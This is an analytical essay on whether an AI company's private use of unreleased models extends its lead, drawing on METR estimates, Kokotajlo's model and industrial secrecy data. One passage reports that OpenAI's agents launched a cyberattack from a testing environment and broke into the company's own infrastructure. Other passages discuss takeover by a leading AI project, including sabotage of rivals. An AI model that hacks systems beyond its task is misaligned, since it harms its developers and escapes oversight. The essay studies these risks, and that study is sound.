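| Pace of AECI gains since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
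| The same comparison with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The comparison with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks in October 2026 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| AI's share of the current acceleration | About 80 percent, very uncertain |

Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR warned that progress may have sped up less on messier work than on well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in their Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the estimate could also be too high if Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, since that would make the latest gains look bigger. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks,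 which raises scores more than ability.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version had a central estimate just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

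For premise 2, the share of the speedup that METR attributes to AI matters more than the total. If models are improving at twice the old pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but it had no decisive evidence that AI was the cause, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

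In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation, that Anthropic's models may have sped up in late 2025 because of a one-off gain that OpenAI got a year earlier from reasoning models. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Developers train them with large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the model gets rewards for good answers. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025. An analysis by Epoch AI also connects the earlier acceleration with reasoning models, and agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused it.

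METR's account is compatible with part of this, because METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. Its 80 percent figure refers to the pace in October 2026. The published data can't distinguish between the two explanations, since either a switch to a better training method or a steady supply of AI labour could produce a single change in slope. METR has seen more evidence than nostalgebraist, which is a reason to give its judgement more weight, but readers can't check the evidence that persuaded it.

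### Why agent hours are not research speed

The figures look inconsistent at first. OpenAI's agents work three times as many hours as its researchers. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and some of its staff estimated a 12-fold speed-up in informal polls. METR estimates that models are improving only about twice as fast.

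OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity. Research depends on a series of steps, and a failure at any of them can hold up the rest. As agents take over the work that is easiest to automate, people spend more of their time on what is left, and that work increasingly limits how fast research can go. If coding takes half the time on a project and agents make it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before.

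Some of the extra code may also have little value. Anthropic said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) distinguished between speed and value in a report on a survey of AI use. People with agents take on extra jobs that agents do well but that would not otherwise have been worth doing. Those jobs look like a large gain when measured by speed, even though they have little value.

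Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold figure implies if each line of code is as good as before. In every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output (Kwa, 2026). In one common kind of model, output is the square root of coding multiplied by everything else, so eight times as much coding gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. Someone who replied to his post described a team that can now test product ideas much faster but finds good ones about as often as before.

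Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the other direction, from the pace of progress to the amount of labour it must have taken. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment. AI models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because they find better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing as before, overall growth doubles only when methods improve three times as fast:

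½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2

To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the pace of finding methods is proportional to √(L × C). If C stays fixed, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Companies that move faster also use up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra therefore guesses, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic now needs about ten times the labour it would have without AI.

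The same model implies a modest speedup for OpenAI. If an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a researcher's, which is a generous assumption, 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday raise total labour from 1 workday to 4.1. Methods then improve about twice as fast (√4.1 ≈ 2), and overall progress is 1.5 times as fast as before (½ × 2 + ½ × 1). This is only an illustration, because nobody knows what an agent-hour is worth or whether labour and experiments matter equally. The gain is smaller if experiments matter more.

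Cotra notes that ten times the labour is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. The match only weakly supports either number. METR gave the polls little weight because staff had not thought much about their answers, and people have been wrong before about how much AI speeds them up. In METR's experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since, and METR thinks they probably save programmers time now. METR has struggled to measure how much, because programmers have become unwilling to work without them. One told METR (2026) that he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

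Staff surveys can also err in the other direction. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 cited one as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied that the survey was little evidence either way because it had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence.

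### Who supplies the ideas

Even at Anthropic, agents do not yet run the whole research process. Chan and Huamani quote METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon.

AI can still speed up a company's progress when people supply the ideas. If agents let a researcher try ten ideas in the time that two used to take, models improve faster even if no agent has a good idea. That is enough for premise 2. The consequences would be much larger if models could also choose what to try, because the supply of ideas would then grow with the number of chips.

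Somebody also has to check what the agents produce. A manager who receives a thousand reports needs a way to find the wrong ones. If only people can do that reliably, their time limits how many agents are worth running.

### Limits on a company's use of its own model

Computing power is the most obvious limit, and OpenAI said it may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Growth in computing power also makes the effect of agents harder to measure. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power by then.

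Safety problems can also keep a company from using what it has built. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents launched a cyberattack from a testing environment on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and agents broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On 20 July the company shut down the service that runs its training environments, and later restored it with heavy restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Fortune (2026) reported that early evidence that one of them, Astra, could hack then led to further security restrictions. From 7 August researchers could run Astra only in more secure environments.

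The following week, the computing power that OpenAI gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers quickly put most of the chips to use on other models, whose computing power rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in this part of OpenAI's research.

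The restrictions may have set back OpenAI's research even though hardly any chips stood idle, because chips switched to an older model may produce less useful results. The figures also cover experiments on Astra more than the work Astra did for researchers as an agent, and OpenAI did not publish what happened to research output. If it had, the episode would have been close to an experiment on what an unreleased model is worth to its developer.

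A company can avoid such restrictions by being less careful. OpenAI could have kept Astra in its ordinary research environment and risked another break-in. So how much a developer can use a model privately depends partly on how much danger the developer will accept, and a rival with lower standards would get more use out of the same model.

### What rivals could also buy

Premise 2 concerns unreleased models, but much of this evidence doesn't separate them from released ones. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays include agents that ran on any model, released or not. Many of its researchers use Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI also sells. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code covers all versions of Claude. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini models that Google also offered to customers, so Google's private advantage came from the system it built around them.

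Rented models can help with research too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests of public models' research abilities. A competitor with no good model of its own can therefore buy some of the same speed-up, unless the seller refuses to serve it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a rough comparison using Anthropic's benchmark scores. An earlier estimate put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and adding recent unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. The unreleased models make it hard to believe that Anthropic made a single jump with the Mythos model and otherwise progressed at the old rate, though he writes that one could still argue this from the public models alone.

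Not all of the unreleased models were far ahead of the public ones. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong commenter noticed that two of the unreleased models in METR's chart have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of about 29 points a year. The commenter thinks they are probably different versions of the same models. Another unreleased model scored much higher, so its advantage over public models was presumably larger. dprkay reads the chart as showing a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, partly because Anthropic was using Mythos internally.

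Developers also have an advantage that doesn't depend on secrecy. In *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink cites both large budgets for running models and early access to them. OpenAI's figure of $7,000 a day for a heavy user is the price a customer would pay. OpenAI pays only for the chips and electricity, so it can afford to run far more agents per researcher than a rival that rents the same model, even after the release.

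## Whether private use makes a lead longer

Premise 3 is that private use of an unreleased model enlarges the developer's lead. That is true of the capability lead, because a company that speeds up while its rival does not will pull further ahead. But once the rival reaches the point where the leader built its model, it can probably build a similar one and speed up just as much, so the time lead stays the same number of months.

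Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, overlooked this when he argued that AI leads could last, and he withdrew the argument when he noticed the oversight.

### Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, asked whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take over the world. In a "soft takeoff", AI transforms the world gradually, with many projects contributing. Many people thought this ruled out such a lead, because one project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined.

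In Kokotajlo's model, the leading project can extend its lead even if everyone else combined finds far more new ideas. Each project discovers ideas and decides whether to share or hoard each one. It can use its own hoard and everything others have shared, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones. Suppose there are 100 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 20 and its closest rival 10, and each finds one new idea a year for every ten it can use. The leader then finds 12 in the first year and the rival 11. If both hoard them all, the leader's advantage grows from 10 ideas to 11, and it keeps growing. Ideas that other projects publish don't close the gap, because they help the leader as much as anyone.

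He also needed to show that the lead would be long enough. He supposed that AI would make progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. He argued that, since that era began, a country with a 30-year lead could have conquered the rest of the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, and he thought leads of that length were fairly common. He expected that a company could keep one for several years, because investors would tolerate losses and because leaks and spying would speed up much less than research.

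Readers criticised Kokotajlo's argument that a company could keep its lead, but none of them found the flaw that he later thought defeated it. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from early 2021, he explained that he had confused a lead counted in hoarded ideas with a lead counted in time. Six hoarded ideas give a company a six-month lead if rivals find one idea a month, but only an 18-day lead if they find ten a month.

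He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows because the car in front is always going faster, but the car behind reaches every point on the ramp three seconds later. The same pattern holds for the projects if they all hoard everything.

Real projects also draw on public research. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader discovers 10 percent of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90 percent from public sources. In his analogy of two cars on a ramp, 90 percent of the front car's acceleration then comes from a strong wind that blows on both cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply, because the car behind no longer has to reach the same point on the ramp to get the same push. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through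 such an acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo retracted only this step. He still believed that a short lead could bring dominance in a fast-moving world, and that such leads were common.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A leader and a rival each advance 1 unit a month on some scale of capability, and the rival is 6 units behind, so the time lead is six months. The leader has just reached point P, where it gets a model that doubles its speed to 2 units a month. A doubling is close to METR's estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

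In Case A the leader keeps the model private. The rival continues at 1 unit a month and reaches P after six months, when the leader is 12 units past P. The rival now has a model as good as the leader's was at P, so it also moves at 2 units a month and needs six months to cover the 12 units. The capability lead has doubled, but the time lead is still six months.

In Case B the rival can use the leader's model from month 3, perhaps because the leader starts selling access to it. The rival is then 3 units short of P and reaches it 1.5 months later, at month 4.5. By then the leader is 9 units ahead and both are moving at 2 units a month, so the time lead has fallen to 4.5 months, although the capability lead has grown from 6 units to 9.

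In Case C the leader also has more computing power at each point than the rival will have when it gets there. The leader moves at 3 units a month from P, and the rival later moves at 2. After six months the leader is 18 units ahead, a distance the rival would need nine months to cover. The time lead then grows by another half a month every month.

| Case | Rival reaches P | Leader's capability lead then | Time lead then |
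|---|---|---|---|
| A: leader keeps the model private | Month 6 | 12 units | 6 months |
| B: rival can use it from month 3 | Month 4.5 | 9 units | 4.5 months |
| Rival can use it at once | Month 3 | 6 units | 3 months |
| C: private, and extra computing power for the leader | Month 6 | 18 units | 9 months, and growing |

Secrecy leaves the leader in Case A three months better off than if the rival could use the model at once, but it only prevents the lead from shrinking. The extra three months in Case C come from the computing power.

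The general rule compares the two companies' speeds at the same place, not at the same moment. If the leader passes a given point at speed v and the rival later passes it at speed w, each unit of progress there changes the time lead by

1/w − 1/v

months. In Case A both pass every point beyond P at 2 units a month, so the change is zero. In Case C it is 1/2 − 1/3, or a sixth of a month per unit, which adds up to three months over 18 units.

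Under this rule, Case A can also be too pessimistic about the leader, because it assumes that the rival speeds up as soon as it reaches P. If the leader's model depends on a trick that the rival doesn't find, the rival continues at 1 unit a month, and at month 6 it needs twelve months to catch up. So independent discovery still limits private leads in AI, even though the leader can use what it has, because the leader gains time only until the rival finds the trick.

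A similar point applies to arguments that growth itself will widen gaps. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the work people can. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that economies could then grow at ever-increasing rates, because more output pays for more AI labour, which produces more output. In its simplest version, with no trade or copying, a country that starts with output Y₀ has after t years an output of

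Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k is a constant. Take k = 0.05 and two countries with starting outputs of 2 and 1. After nine years the larger country produces 20 and the smaller about 1.8, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11. Yet the smaller country reaches 20 in year 19, ten years after the larger one, and it was ten years behind at the start too. Growth of this kind is a smooth version of Case A. It can make one country overwhelmingly larger than another without putting the smaller one any further behind in time.

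### Progress that comes to everyone at once

Kokotajlo's wind stands for anything that speeds up every company's research on the same date, however far each has got. Public research does this, and so does growth in computing power if rivals can buy as much as the leader.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models research with both kinds of acceleration. A company's research speeds up as its own models improve, becoming ten times as productive for the same computing power over the modeled period. Its computing power also doubles every six months, regardless of its progress. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace, so this growth doubles the pace every year. A company at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that beats human experts in every domain. Gan took that figure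 from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, and stresses that such inputs are not estimates.

Gan uses the model to study how fast companies race, not how long leads last, but the same equations answer that question. Suppose two companies have equal computing power and one starts six months after the other. They need the same total amount of research to finish, so the follower's finishing month T satisfies

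2^(T/12) − 2^(6/12) = 2^(18/12) − 1

which gives T ≈ 20.4. The leader finishes in month 18, so its six-month lead has shrunk to about 2.4 months. The capability lead has gone the other way. When the follower starts, the leader has covered about a tenth of the scale. When the leader finishes, the follower is only about halfway.

Neither company has leaked or published anything here. The follower gains time because it does the same work half a year later with more chips.

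The gaps between real companies are already short. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the lead between the top American AI companies at 0 to 2 months, while *AI 2027* had put its fictional leader 3 to 9 months ahead of the others. One reader objected that no company could accurately be called the leader anymore, since different companies were ahead in different areas. Companies were using their own models heavily by then, so private use had evidently not produced long leads. This is only weak evidence against premise 3, because outsiders mostly compare released models, and the models were less useful for research then than they are now.

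### What could lengthen a time lead

To lengthen its capability lead, a company has to turn it into something the rival will still lack when the rival reaches the same point. Computing power is the clearest candidate. If pace rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the leader in Case C needs 1.5² = 2.25 times as much of it as the rival will have at the same stage.

A model can help a company get more work from each chip. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), a newsletter, describes how OpenAI's models helped design its Jalapeño chip, and how a coding agent running on the Astra model later helped program it. On selected parts of a language model, the AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. But a rival with a model as good as Astra could make similar improvements to its own chips, so on their own these gains belong to Case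 A. They lengthen the lead only if the rival can't get the chips, or can't copy the improvements once it has such a model.

Extra computing power may also make the leader's ideas worth more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few changes that help more at larger scales of training. If so, a rival with fewer chips could know exactly what the leader had done and still benefit less from it.

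A company needs capital to buy computing power and talented people to help use it, and Kokotajlo thought that investors and talent would flock to a project known to be in front. Forethought describes how the first company to automate AI research could entrench a temporary lead by buying most of the world's AI computing power. It could afford this either because its demonstrations attract more investment or because its better algorithms let it earn more from each chip. RAND, an American policy research organisation, likewise describes a loop in which capabilities, real-world deployment and reinvestment widen the gap between leaders and followers. Much of this depends on showing or selling what the company has, because a model that nobody outside knows about cannot attract investors.

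The leader could also slow the rival down. Large companies sometimes lobby for rules that make their market harder to enter, and Forethought adds the possibility of sabotage, such as cyberattacks on a competitor's research. In the worked example, holding the rival to 1 unit a month after it reaches P turns a six-month lead into a twelve-month one.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in a post that Liberty quotes that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available. He said it had raised productivity so much that his team moved some plans forward by six months. This is good evidence that an unreleased model is valuable to its developer. It doesn't show that OpenAI's lead grew by six months, because the comparison is with OpenAI's own earlier schedule. A rival that later gets an equally good model can bring its plans forward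 too.

Liberty asks whether a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses", and suggests that the gap may reproduce itself if each unreleased model helps to build the next before competitors catch up with the last. In Case A of the worked example, the gap does survive from one model to the next, but it doesn't get longer. To lengthen it, the leader needs an advantage that grows with each model and that the rival doesn't also get when it reaches the same stage.

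### What could shorten it

Later ideas may be harder to find than earlier ones. This slows the leader first, which narrows its capability lead, but the rival faces the same difficulties when it reaches that point. The time lead shrinks only if the leader has to wait for something that becomes available to both at the same time. Suppose that in Case A the leader gets 12 units past P after six months and cannot go further until a new generation of chips arrives in month 12. The rival reaches the same point in month 12, so if both can buy the chips, the leader no longer has a lead.

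*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models whether AI's help with research outpaces the growing difficulty of further progress. It divides the strength of the help that gets into the next model by the rate at which progress becomes harder. If this ratio, R, is above 1, a small extra gain in capability leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the extra gain fades. More researchers or computing power can speed up progress without changing R, so rapid progress doesn't prove that gains are compounding. A company may also cross into the compounding range before anyone can see the difference.

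Even when R is above 1, gains cannot compound faster than the company can build successors. In Burtsev's model, an extra gain grows at most R-fold in each cycle, however much research the company does. With R = 2 and a six-month cycle, the gain at most doubles every six months. As research gets harder, R eventually falls below 1 again unless a new approach opens more room for progress. So a company whose gains compound may have only a limited time to use its lead.

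Experiments need computing power as well as labour, so a shortage of computing power could stop AI labour from speeding up research much. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can substitute for computing power. Their basic model implies that it can, so a company with enough AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips. A version that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced models implies that the two are complements, each of limited use without the other. The answer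 depends on which version is right, and the data cover only four companies.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary AI company with the same total computing power as today's but fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who thinks this company would make much less progress should also think that a company with a huge number of very fast automated researchers would make much more. This is a fair challenge to people who think computing power is all that matters. It is weaker against people who think that extra researchers help less and less, since halving a team can reduce progress more than doubling it would increase progress.

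Whether labour can replace chips matters much more for the size of a capability lead than for the length of a time lead. If it can, the private model in Case A may make the leader far more than twice as fast, but the rival will later get the same speedup. If it can't, the model adds little, and the company with more chips gains time with or without a secret.

Public research shortens leads and also limits what private use can achieve. If the leader gets 90 percent of its progress from public sources, a model that doubles its in-house research raises its total speed by only 10 percent. Kokotajlo thought an advantage big enough for world domination was still likely if a single corporation did 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Gan concludes that nobody can get ahead if every company publishes its findings immediately.

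A rival may also be able to use the leader's model. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* describes a scenario in which OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9, and takes the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. This is a more extreme form of Case B, because the follower skips stages of development as well as speeding up. Others replied that a company could keep its best models for itself and release weaker ones, or limit how much work outsiders could do with its models. Another reply was that someone would probably steal the weights. The scenario is a strong argument for using secrecy to protect a lead, but not to extend one.

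### Whether one company can do without everyone else

In 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, raised a doubt about private leads in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool, which develops tools that help its staff develop better tools, keeps nearly all of the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

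The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would improve one another, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse they had seen, along with video conferencing and hypertext. He understood what such tools would look like years before almost anyone else. But the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought the tools fell short because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

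Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, replied that the difference is how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents, but people still had to think of every improvement. Hanson did not see why AI would have a bigger advantage here than a team of people with good tools. Evidence from AI companies now favours Yudkowsky here, since agents write much of the code for the next model and run many of the experiments. Hanson's point about users has held up better, because a model used only by its developer will be applied to fewer kinds of problem than one with millions of customers.

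Hanson also listed conditions that affect how likely one competitor is to overwhelm the others. Unequal resources, early wins that make later ones easier, and products that depend on a few crucial choices make this more likely, while leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's products make it less likely. He thought the farming and industrial revolutions had less extreme winners than the origin of life because information leaked much more easily by then.

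Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Kokotajlo's model on related grounds. Companies routinely pay to use one another's private innovations. A company that refuses to sell has less money to buy what it needs, including computers, and falls behind competitors that trade. He thought this would matter more once AI was valuable, because a company that refused to sell would give up much more income. Kokotajlo answered that investors can support a company through years of losses. A better answer is that an AI company can sell access to its models without revealing how it made them. It then has to hold back only its newest model, and can buy chips with the income from older ones.

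Burtsev compared a simulation of three closed laboratories, which share little, with one of three open laboratories, which improve one another's research but could not sustain compounding gains alone. The open group takes 2.8 years to get from AGI to far more capable AI, while the closed laboratories take 6.1 years, even though Burtsev gave the open group 20 percent less research effort. He chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanisms, so the exact figures mean little. But a company that stops sharing may lengthen its lead over its rivals and still progress more slowly than it would if laboratories shared their research.

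### Which lead gives power over others

Whether Kokotajlo's retraction rules out the idea that a private lead could make a company dominant depends on which kind of lead brings power. He had assumed that power came from a lead in time, and that the time needed would shrink as progress sped up. When a reader suggested that power came from a lead in ideas, Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". The two views are close. If 30 years of progress was once enough for dominance and progress is now ten times as fast, a three-year lead will produce the same gap in capability.

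The capability lead is a better measure of power at a given moment than the time lead. When ships changed slowly, a navy ten years ahead of its enemy would have had only a modest advantage, but by 1860 it could have sunk the enemy's whole fleet. In the worked example, the leader in Case B has lost a month and a half of its time lead, yet it is further ahead of the rival in capability than when it started. If shared acceleration instead makes both companies ten times as fast, the capability lead stays at 6 units while the time lead falls to 18 days, so the leader has the same advantage but much less time to use it.

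A time lead matters because power over others takes time to acquire. Forethought considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. In its example, the company has the only advanced AI and $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while everyone else has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion in nine months and overtakes them. If doubling takes a year, it has only about $1.7 trillion by then. Forethought at first expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, but later decided that faster growth was more plausible. It still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

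Christiano was more willing to believe that a country could do it. He agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo thought they might have been talking about different scenarios, because he had imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, with the help of AI and perhaps some trickery, rather than fighting it. A company that succeeded would not have to build its own industry and army, so a short lead might be enough.

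## Which historical record of private leads applies to AI models

Premise 4 is that the record of short private leads comes mostly from unpublished theories and similar results. This fairly describes the examples people usually cite, but it helps the objection only if a more suitable record would show longer leads. Manufacturing is a more suitable record, because manufacturers used their secrets every day, and it doesn't show longer leads. Rivals generally learned how a new product or process worked within about a year.

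A base rate depends on which past cases the forecaster counts. Someone estimating how long a new restaurant will survive could look at all new businesses, all restaurants, or the five restaurants that opened on the same street, and would get a different answer from each group. Five restaurants are too few for a reliable estimate, but the larger groups include many businesses that are not much like the new one. For a secret lead in AI, the main groups of past cases to consider are scientific discoveries, industrial products and processes, and classified government work.

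### Science, industry and classified work

Scientific leads are short mainly because scientists end them by publishing. Even at a rediscovery rate of 10 percent a year, a scientist who kept a result secret would have had a 50 percent chance of staying ahead for six and a half years. The objection that science is a poor guide is therefore right. Its record mostly shows how soon people disclose results when they benefit from doing so, whereas a company with a useful secret has reason to keep it.

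In industry, the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms in a 1985 study to measure how fast technological information leaks to rivals, which nobody had done systematically before. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year. These averages measure how soon rivals had the information, and using it could take longer, since a competitor that understands a new way of making steel still has to build the mill.

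Mansfield's year covers information that got out by any route, while the six and a half years for science covers only independent rediscovery, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Together, they suggest that most industrial secrets get out long before anyone would have rediscovered them at the rates seen in science.

Leads in classified work vary the most, from three months for one of GCHQ's methods to about sixteen years for differential cryptanalysis, and longer ones may still be secret. This record gives the strongest support for expecting long leads in AI, but few outsiders were looking for differential cryptanalysis, while AI companies have well-funded rivals working on the same problems. A government that classified one company's research would not stop the others from searching.

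### Products and processes

Economists divide industrial inventions into products, which a firm sells, and processes, which are ways of making things. Anyone can buy a new pump and take it apart, but the firm can keep a new way of casting the pump's parts secret.

The distinction matters because an unreleased model also stays inside the company that developed it. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987), 650 research managers in 130 lines of business rated ways of protecting the advantage from an invention on a scale from 1 ("not at all effective") to 7 ("very effective").

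| Means of protection | Average rating for processes | Average rating for products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time (being first) | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Secrecy protects processes better than patents do, but it protects products less well than patents used to prevent copying. Levin and colleagues attribute this difference to inventors' incentives. A firm with a better product wants to advertise it and get it to customers, who can then examine it. A firm with a better process may avoid patenting it, because a patent would disclose its details or even reveal that it exists.

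But even for processes, the managers rated secrecy less effective than being first, or than cutting costs by gaining experience sooner. The three ratings also tended to rise and fall together across industries, as one would expect if secrecy mostly helps a firm use a head start.

The survey also asked how long a competitor would need to duplicate an invention well enough to affect the market. Levin and colleagues found that the times were very similar for processes and products, with products only slightly quicker and cheaper to duplicate in most categories. So although processes are easier to hide, hiding them seems to have given little extra time. In 34 of the 130 industries, no means of protecting a process scored above 5, compared with 11 industries for products.

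One reason may be that rivals did not need to see the process. The managers rated a firm's own independent research as the most effective way to learn about a competitor's technology, for both products and processes. Taking the invention apart was much more useful for products than for processes. One executive who tested the questionnaire said that working out what a competitor had done could also help a firm's own research in other directions.

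The number of capable rivals was also small. The typical answer was that three to five firms could duplicate a major invention, and six to ten an ordinary one. A handful of capable companies is therefore normal for a major industrial invention, so Merton's warning about fields with few competent people does not by itself show that the industrial record doesn't apply to AI.

These are the opinions of managers in the 1980s at established manufacturers with publicly traded securities, so small start-ups are missing. The managers may also have used the scale differently from one another. The gap between secrecy's ratings for processes and for products is large enough to be meaningful despite these problems, but a difference of a tenth of a point means little.

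Patent data suggest the same pattern as the survey. Davison finds that other patents cite product patents sooner than process patents, and takes this as a sign that knowledge about products spreads faster. Patents are public, though, so the study provides little evidence about processes that firms kept secret.

### Whether a model used in-house is a process

A model that a company uses only for its own work fits the definition of a process well. Customers never handle it, and the company uses it as a factory uses a machine tool it designed for itself. Rivals see what the company produces with the model's help, but the company can keep the model itself secret.

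The recipe for training a model is a process in an even stronger sense, because it usually stays secret after the model is released. Customers who pay for access to a model can learn something from its answers, but they can't take it apart as they could a pump. An AI company can therefore sell a product while keeping the process behind it secret, as many manufacturers do. Under the distinction between products and processes, the case for secrecy is strongest for the recipe and slightly weaker for the unreleased model.

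The comparison with secret manufacturing processes is weaker because most AI companies plan to sell the model. A factory might use a secret process for as long as it makes the goods, while an unreleased model is often a product awaiting release. Once the company releases it, anyone can test what it does. A model's weights are also much easier to take all at once than a manufacturing process, which is usually spread across machines, suppliers and the habits of the people who run it.

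Internal use isn't fully private either. A report for the Advanced Technology Program at NIST argues that commercial use of new knowledge, including new processes, tends to reveal at least some of it. Competitors might infer a factory's new process from a price they can't match, or an AI company's unreleased model from a run of quick releases or a proof that no public model could have found.

A third difference, with the opposite implication, is that an industrial process usually makes one kind of thing more cheaply, while a model can do many kinds of work, including research on its successor. The industrial record has few cases like that, so it may understate what a year of secret use is worth to an AI company. But the record gives no reason to think that the lead would last two years instead of one.

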